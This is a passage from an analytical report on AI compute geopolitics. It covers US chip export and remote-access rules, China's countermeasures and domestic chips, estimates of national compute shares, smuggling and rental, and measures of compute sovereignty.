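| GB200 (Blackwell generation) | about 40,000 | about 300 |

Just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, priced at around $13 million in total, are enough to reach the threshold. This is tiny by the standards of the leading developers: at 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 50 years to match the largest known training run. But they could train a good model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800-hours, which 758 chips could supply in five months. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover a project like DeepSeek's, but it also covers many companies that rent chips for ordinary business.

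An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between sites if the sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If two unlinked data centres each rent 400 H100s to a Chinese company, each provides about 6.3 million TPP and neither needs a licence. If the operator links them, the total is 12.7 million and it needs a licence. Morrison Foerster therefore advise companies with several sites to consider keeping their Chinese customers' compute separate.

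The rule also applies when chips change use after delivery. Suppose a Thai company buys 1,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. It would need a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

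Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what a Chinese customer does with them, and an operator often cannot see what its customers run.

### The five countries

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau believes chips in these countries are more likely than usual to end up in China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep chips with owners American regulators can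 reach, but it also leaves these countries more dependent on American cloud companies.

The bureau can add other countries to the list. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and further licence requirements. The last part of the rule requires chip makers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to do so for customers from restricted countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own designs made abroad.

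Singapore's government at first defended the country's reputation, saying that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). At a summit in Manila on 17 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their AI chips (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). By the next day, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

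Singapore had good reason to cooperate, since the rule could end South-East Asia's data centre boom (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia had already tried to reassure Washington by requiring companies, from July 2025, to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping American AI chips, but it was still on the list.

Companies reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, collects several reports from the region. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers they could not deliver servers already on order. According to the reports, some data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans. If these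 reports are right, the rule has cut supply much more than its text requires, because suppliers would rather lose sales than risk breaking it.

### China's countermeasures

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of applying its laws beyond its borders, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, the state-run Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

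China could back up its earlier threats because it dominates the refining of several metals that the electronics industry needs. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips and optical equipment. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the next day China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

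The largest confrontation came in 2025. In September the export bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. In October China announced controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The controls copied the American method of regulating foreign products, and a foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

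China won a concession on American export controls when Washington set one aside as part of a trade truce. This weakened the argument that the controls protect national security and are not up for negotiation. Someone who sees compute mainly as a bargaining tool might count the episode as a success, because the United States got its rare earths.

### China's own chips

China has also responded by buying fewer American chips and making more of its own. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and it reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia product designed for China. The government also reportedly ordered data centres built with state money to use only domestic AI chips. These orders guarantee customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors even when Washington allows Nvidia to sell to China.

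Output is still small, at about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and the chips are less powerful. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has about three times the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei would need 2.5 million 910Cs to match the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026, and Nvidia sells more than Google's suppliers do.

Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to make fine features by exposing each wafer repeatedly with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make. Some of Huawei's chips contained parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary. TSMC stopped deliveries in 2024 after discovering that the parts were going to Huawei. Huawei's output before then therefore overstates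 what China could make alone at the time.

### Have the controls worked?

If US export controls on advanced chips were meant to limit China's computing power, the evidence is fairly good that they did. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to rent chips abroad or buy them through intermediaries, which they would have little reason to do if equally good chips were available at home.

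The DeepSeek models that critics often cite as proof that the export controls failed were trained on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. They are good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but weaker evidence about the rules that replaced them, under which Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell DeepSeek the same chips.

Leaks are a more serious problem for defenders of export controls. Nanos and colleagues believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China. Such estimates are uncertain, but even a much lower figure would be a large addition to China's supply. The researchers also point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Chips delivered inside the United States are not exports, so the November rule does not cover them. The Remote Access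 Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the government regulate remote access.

The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to judge. A defender can argue that China's many skilled researchers would have closed the average gap of seven months with American models if they had had the chips. A critic can reply that seven months is a small lead after years of controls, and that Moonshot AI came close to the frontier in 2026 despite them. Nobody can observe what China would have built without controls, and Washington changed its policy so often that it is difficult to attribute the gap to any one version. Controls also take time to have an effect, because companies keep using the chips they already have.

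The most common economic objection is that the controls pushed China into building a competitor to Nvidia. China had been subsidising its chip industry since long before 2022, and its orders against buying Nvidia's products suggest that it would favour Huawei even without the controls. But the controls did change the choices of private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia. Once they adapt it, they may not switch back. Nvidia also loses revenue that it could spend on research. Defenders of the controls answer that demand elsewhere exceeds what Nvidia can make, so it can sell the chips withheld from China to other customers.

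If the aim was to keep AI out of China's armed forces, the controls have probably achieved much less. Gupta and Reddie describe small models that guide drones and pick out targets, and these run on hardware far below any of the American thresholds. An army could also get the few hundred advanced chips it needs for a larger model much more easily than a company could get the hundreds of thousands it needs to compete with OpenAI.

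## How much compute does each country have?

It would be easier to judge the export controls if anyone knew how much compute China has. Published estimates of China's share of the world total run from about 5% to 15%. Estimates of the American share agree much better, at around three-quarters. Epoch AI and its researchers produced the three main counts:

| Basis of the count | Date | United States | China | Main limitation |
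|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total |
| Chip imports, plus chips China makes | Since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Relies on customs records |
| Ownership of chips | End of 2025 | over 70% for the five largest companies alone | just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled and rented chips |

Some chips count toward different countries' totals depending on the method. In Johor, Malaysia, the American company Oracle provides a large cluster for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A count by location would assign the cluster to Malaysia, while a count by owner would assign it to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the compute Chinese companies can use, includes it in China's total.

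### Clusters, imports and owners

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* bases its cluster count on a search of company announcements, older lists of supercomputers and the web for machines that could train large AI models. To be counted, a machine had to use AI chips, stand on a single campus and, when it started up, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cutoff was about 2,000 H100s.

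The researchers think that the country shares are broadly representative, although the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. But the dataset includes only machines that someone has written about publicly. Staff at the US central bank treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little (Federal Reserve (2026)). Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, also discloses little about the clusters that use its own chips. If most of Google's clusters are missing, the American share may also be too low.

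The import count covers many more chips. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records can show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds the chips that China makes for itself and finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Sun Media's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, says that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China's share is 18% by number of chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

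The ownership count gives China the smallest share. It divides chip makers' sales among buyers. For China, Epoch AI uses the revenue Nvidia reports from Chinese customers and assigns China nearly all the chips designed for that market, such as the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Google alone had around 5 million.

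This count lists chips under the country where their owner is based. If Microsoft installs chips in a data centre in Ireland, they are American in this count and Irish in the other two. The count also includes chips that are not yet running, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale.

Smuggled chips explain much of the gap between China's 5% share in the ownership count and its 10% share in the import count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world total. Chips from smaller Chinese designers, which the ownership count also omits, add about 1%. ChinaTalk's figures for nine of these designers, including the chip businesses of Alibaba and Baidu, total about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Adding both groups of chips brings China's share to between 9 and 10%. The close match with the import count may be partly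 coincidence, since customs records include smuggled chips only if someone declares them.

The cluster count's 15% is harder to reconcile with the others. It is the oldest of the three figures, and Epoch AI finds that China's share of ownership has fallen over time. Because the count's coverage is so low, a few unusually well-documented Chinese machines could also have raised the share. China's share will probably keep falling. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

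### Other countries

All other countries together have about 10% of the total by the cluster count and 18% by the import count. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had some of the best scientific supercomputers, have only marginal shares of AI clusters, according to Epoch AI.

Figures for other countries are much less reliable than those for the United States, because one large site can change them completely. Epoch AI's cluster data includes a planned site in India with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and another in South Korea with 5.1 million. It also lists a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with 20 million, which is as much as the largest chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. These are rough conversions from developers' announced power capacity, and some of the plans will shrink or fail. If the Abu Dhabi campus opens at full size, the United Arab Emirates will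 be one of the world's largest holders of compute when counted by location, but perhaps not when counted by owner, since several American companies will help to operate the campus.

### China's official total

China publishes a national total for AI compute. On 21 April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflop/s at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The United States publishes no such total because private companies own most of its infrastructure and measure it in different ways.

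The South China Morning Post compared the ministry's figure with China's total on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its article, republished by The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, found that the ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times as large. The article reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of Chinese compute, but warned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

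A ratio of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list had a total of about 0.31 exaflop/s. Part of the gap comes from numerical precision. The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. The ministry's figure is for a format suited to AI, almost certainly 16-bit, though the announcement didn't specify. The Star estimates that by the list's standard, 1,882 exaflop/s would be 8 to 16 times lower, between 120 and 230. This is consistent with the H100's ratings, which are 15 times lower at 64 bits than at 16.

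Machines missing from the list explain nearly all of the remaining factor of roughly 400 to 700. The list includes only machines that their owners choose to submit. Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. Most commercial AI clusters are also missing, whatever their country. In March 2025 Colossus was rated at 200 exaflop/s at 16 bits, while the fastest American machine on the list, El Capitan, scores 1.8 exaflop/s at 64 bits. The same comparison could therefore be misread as evidence of an enormous hidden stock of American compute.

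Converting the ministry's figure into H100-equivalents is more useful. An H100 has a rated speed of about 0.99 petaflop/s at 16 bits, and an exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s, so the calculation is:

1,882,000 petaflop/s ÷ 0.99 petaflop/s per H100 ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

The divisor is consistent with Colossus, whose 200,000 chips provide 200 exaflop/s, or 1 petaflop/s each. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, which is close to the result here.

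The match holds only if the ministry's figure uses dense 16-bit ratings. If data centres instead reported 8-bit or sparse 16-bit speeds, China's total would be about 950,000 H100-equivalents.

The two totals are also comparable only if they cover the same chips. Epoch AI's total is 2 million with smuggled chips and a little over 1 million without them. A Chinese data centre might well report smuggled chips to the ministry, because selling them is legal in China, but the announcement did not list the hardware it covered. If the ministry's total excludes smuggled chips, it must include a lot of compute that Epoch AI's does not, such as older chips or those of the smaller Chinese designers. So although the agreement between the totals is encouraging, it does not confirm Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

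Two other official totals allow a comparison over time. One is from the National Data Administration, a separate government body, and appears in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The other is the ministry's next figure, in CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). The same conversion gives:

| Date | Source of the total | Exaflop/s | H100-equivalents |
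|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| End of June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The totals rise by about 300 exaflop/s each quarter, so the two bodies probably use similar data. They imply growth of 37% in six months, or about 1.9-fold in a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Unless growth elsewhere has slowed sharply, China's own statistics support Epoch AI's finding that the country's share is shrinking. The December total is the fairest one to compare with Epoch AI's 2 million, which is for the end of 2025. The December total is about a fifth lower.

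These totals are for installed hardware, and much less may be available to a particular user. CCPIT reports that a national platform for allocating computing power can schedule 110,000 petaflop/s, about 7% of the December total. CCTV News gives a utilisation rate of 71.4%, but this is for racks in all of China's computing facilities, and a full rack can still contain idle chips.

### The Chinese machine that topped the list

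In June 2026 a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place, with a speed of 2.198 exaflop/s. It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). If China's other entries stayed the same, LineShine raised the country's total on the list about eightfold, to 2.5 exaflop/s, so the ministry's June figure is now only about 870 times that total.

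The ratio fell from 6,000 to 870 because someone submitted a machine called LineShine to the TOP500 list. Its entry gives 2025 as the installation year, so it was probably already in Shenzhen when the newspaper made its comparison in April.

LineShine adds very little to China's AI compute because it uses 13.8 million cores in ordinary processors and has no AI accelerators. The TOP500 organisers also run a test that allows lower precision, which is closer to AI work. LineShine came fourth on that test, at 7.92 exaflop/s. This was only 3.6 times its 64-bit score, while El Capitan's result was 9.2 times its 64-bit score. About 8,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit rating equal to LineShine's result, and Colossus had 25 times that many chips in early 2025.

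Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if hyperscalers submitted their systems (The Express Tribune (2026)). He and other experts thought China more likely wanted recognition for its chip design. China has not resumed submitting machines in large numbers. LineShine was still first on the November TOP500 list, which had no other big new system from China (TOP500 (2026)).

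### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first looks at the export side and counts chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. These come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and two cases account for almost 90% of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that redirected them to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia has recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

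Most of these allegations remain unproven, so Epoch AI discounts them. It allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It then scales the total up to include undetected smuggling, which is the most uncertain step. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

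The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 distributors. Some sold dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000. Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulations, giving slightly more weight to the first, to get an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

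That interval may be too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the error only to the extent that their errors are independent, and these two rely on some of the same cases. The lower end of the interval is barely above the quantity already alleged.

Other researchers' estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent either. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the think tank's model. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case, so another large case could change these estimates considerably.

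Some estimates appear to disagree only because they use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 466,000 chips for the same period, or 663,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation.

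Trade statistics offer evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the same chips as in the known cases, so they cannot simply be added to Epoch AI's total.

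Nanos and colleagues estimate more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which suggests a higher number. If this is the power for whole sites, it would run about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. However, the estimate dates from December 2026 and may include chips that arrived after Epoch AI's count ended.

### Chips outside mainland China

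Chinese companies also have access to chips that have never entered the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Admitting them all would raise the ministry's June total by more than a quarter. Wccftech's *China’s stealth pipeline for NVIDIA and AMD chips* cites an industry source, quoted by Reuters, who thought that up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries within a year.

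Rented chips are harder to count. Some deals are public, such as Tencent's agreement in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These provide about as much compute as 37,500 H100s. But cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American ones, and none would give a figure.

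*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported deals. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and further adjustments reduce this to about 9 million.

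The upper bound is what China could rent if it took every chip on the market, and King considers the lower figure much more likely. But secret deals go unreported, so the true amount could easily be higher. ChinaTalk includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals and estimates about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

King calculates that even a modest amount of rented compute, 670,000 H100-equivalents, could add more than 60% to the roughly 1.1 million that Chinese companies own legally. If smuggled chips are also counted in China's total, the increase is a little over a third.

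Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because communication with distant data centres is slow. This argument is not very convincing, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, inside the data centre. All of these estimates predate the November 2026 rule on remote access, which may already have reduced the amount that China rents.

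### Estimating the total from supply and demand

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate combines rented compute with the chips inside China:

| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
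| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, between the official totals for December and March. The figure for Chinese chips is based on their specifications, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the chips perform that well in practice.

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China's AI services and developers need. He added up the inference for chatbots, business software, recommendations, video generation and surveillance, and found that it would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Business customers were the largest category, at about 50,000, while hundreds of millions of casual users needed only about 1,000 in total.

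Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night, so Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference

For training, he started from DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million H800-hours for V3 and raised it by half, because he suspects that Chinese companies understate their compute. Estimates for other developers brought the national total to 298 million hours a year. If each chip trains models for four months of the year, at 80% utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours:

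298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100-equivalents for training

The two add up to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million, the same as the supply-side estimate. A rate of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

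ChinaTalk considers the match a sign that both estimates may be about right, though Corvino admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. His calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. Only about 280,000 are in use at any moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, which is less than the official total for chips inside China, even before adding the rented ones. The answer depends so heavily on how many chips are idle that it provides little support for the supply-side estimate.

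## When does a country control the compute it uses?

A data centre in Johor counts towards Malaysia's total when compute is counted by location, but the Malaysian government may have little control over it if an American company runs it and a Chinese company rents it. Governments that want this control call it "compute sovereignty" but rarely define the term. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) splits it into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies designed the chips.

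These levels leave out the user, who has to be considered separately because a company can train a model remotely on rented chips. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on the customer's nationality.

### Who hosts the cloud and who runs it

Hawkins and her colleagues applied their levels to cloud regions, the places where a cloud company runs data centres and rents out their capacity. They covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 225 regions, of which 132 offered AI accelerators. The 132 were in 33 countries. Customers could rent chips suited to training in 24 of these countries, and only chips suited to inference in the other nine. Brazil was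 the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

A New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald in 2025 dates the data to the end of 2024 and gives the nationality of the providers. Together the two reports show how much the picture depends on the level:

| Regions with accelerators | United States | China | Europe | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
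| By location | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| By provider's nationality | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |

American companies had 63 of their 87 regions abroad, and Chinese companies had 19 of their 39. Outside the United States and China, American companies ran roughly three-quarters of the regions.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Most came from Nvidia, and even among the 19 regions that Chinese companies ran abroad, 16 used Nvidia chips. A country that rented from Alibaba to avoid depending on the United States was therefore probably still using American chips.

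If sovereignty requires both a domestic location and a domestic provider, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had it. This result partly reflects the choice of the nine providers in the census. All are from the United States, China or Europe, so the census could not include a Korean or Indian company's data centre in its own country. The study includes the caveat that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets.

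A count of regions is also a poor measure of capacity, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The European Union equals the United States by this count, but the Carnegie Endowment found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

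The same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, had carried out a smaller census in October 2023 for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They looked up which Nvidia chips six American and Chinese providers offered in each of their 187 regions, and sorted countries by the best chip available.

Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training at the time. The paper calls these the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only the V100, a 2017 chip that could run finished models but was slow at training large ones. In all other countries, the Compute Desert, none of the six providers offered GPUs.

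The labels are meant to show what each government could regulate. A country in the Compute North could require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training starts on its territory. A country in the Compute South could decide which models run there but would have less influence over how developers build them. People in the Compute Desert who use AI in the cloud rely on models that companies train and run under other countries' laws.

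Ten experts interviewed by the researchers helped explain the pattern. A developer can usually send a training job to the United States without losing much speed, so providers have little reason to spread their best chips across countries. Inference is more sensitive to distance, because users of a voice assistant notice the delay if the server is far away. That would explain why the older chips were more evenly distributed. The gap would close with time if providers were only installing new chips at home first, but it may last if concentrating chips saves them money.

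Some of the labels are surprising. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, was in the Compute South with Switzerland. Finland was in the Compute Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs, because the census covered neither public machines nor AMD's chips. The United Arab Emirates was also in the Compute Desert, two years before the US government approved large chip sales to one of its companies. The labels are best read as a record of what six cloud companies offered in late 2023. By the end of 2024, the number of countries with training chips had risen from 17 to 24, counting the United States and China, but some of that rise may be due to the three providers the researchers added.

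### How home-country law reaches a data centre abroad

International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies wherever they are. A data centre in Kenya run by an American company is therefore subject to both Kenyan and American law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data that an American company holds in any country. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) explains that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work, including abroad.

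Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often this second kind of authority could apply. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries, with a total value of $360 billion. The list includes planned projects and ends in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclosed their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing power:

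| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. The paper's figure of 53% for the foreign-operated share of investment is the sum of the American and Chinese shares. But most of the Chinese share is in China itself, and without it the foreign share is about 49%.

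The data also show that American companies accounted for all the investment linked to American or Chinese operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. The American group is spread across the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, while the Chinese group is mostly in Africa and South Asia and includes Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had investment from both. Malaysia is missing from that list, though Huynh describes it as deliberately hosting both Amazon and Alibaba so that neither superpower can cut it off. This suggests that the data are too incomplete to establish any single country's position.

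To estimate the total reach of American law, Richardson and colleagues added the compute on American soil, which they took to be 54% of the world's, to the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 54% covers large data centres of every kind. For AI compute, the estimates in the previous section suggest that about 75% is in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run 56% of the remaining 15%, their share of the total is about 83%. Both figures are rough. Projects with unknown operators are counted as non-American, which probably makes the figures too low, but some of those projects may never open.

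Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim does not amount to control. The claim has to survive the host country's objections, and the company has to cooperate. If both conditions are met, a government could have operators keep records of large training runs, check what developers say about their compute, or refuse service to a customer. For this reason, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that the United States benefits when AI developers rent from American cloud companies instead of buying their own hardware. A foreign government can cite the same American oversight as a reason for its developers to own their hardware.

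### One data centre and four countries

An invented example shows how the four questions interact. Suppose that a company from country B opens a data centre in country A with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips come from a designer in country C, and a company from country D rents the whole site. Before it opened, A had 2,000 H100-equivalents, B had 30,000, C had 50,000 and D had 5,000. All of these were at home, with domestic operators and users, and all the chips came from C. The national totals are now:

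| Rule for counting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data centre stands | 12,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Who runs it | 2,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Who designed the chips | 0 | 0 | 97,000 | 0 |
| Who uses it | 2,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |

Every row adds up to 97,000, but the ranking changes. A has more than twice as much as D when compute is counted by location, while D has more than seven times as much as A when it is counted by use. A report that took A's total from the first row and B's from the second would count the new site twice.

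None of the four governments has full control of the site, and each could interfere with it in a different way:

- A's government can refuse planning permission, cut off the electricity or seize the building. If it seizes the building it gets the chips, but perhaps not the staff and software that make them useful.
- B's government can order its company to hand over data or drop the customer, and D's company could lose its compute within a day.
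- C's government can block spare parts and newer chips. The installed chips would go on working, so the effect would take years.
- D's government can regulate what its own company trains there. It has no power over the site itself, and any of the other three can interrupt the work.

Country D gains the most compute from the arrangement when an analyst counts by use, but it is also the most exposed to the decisions of others.

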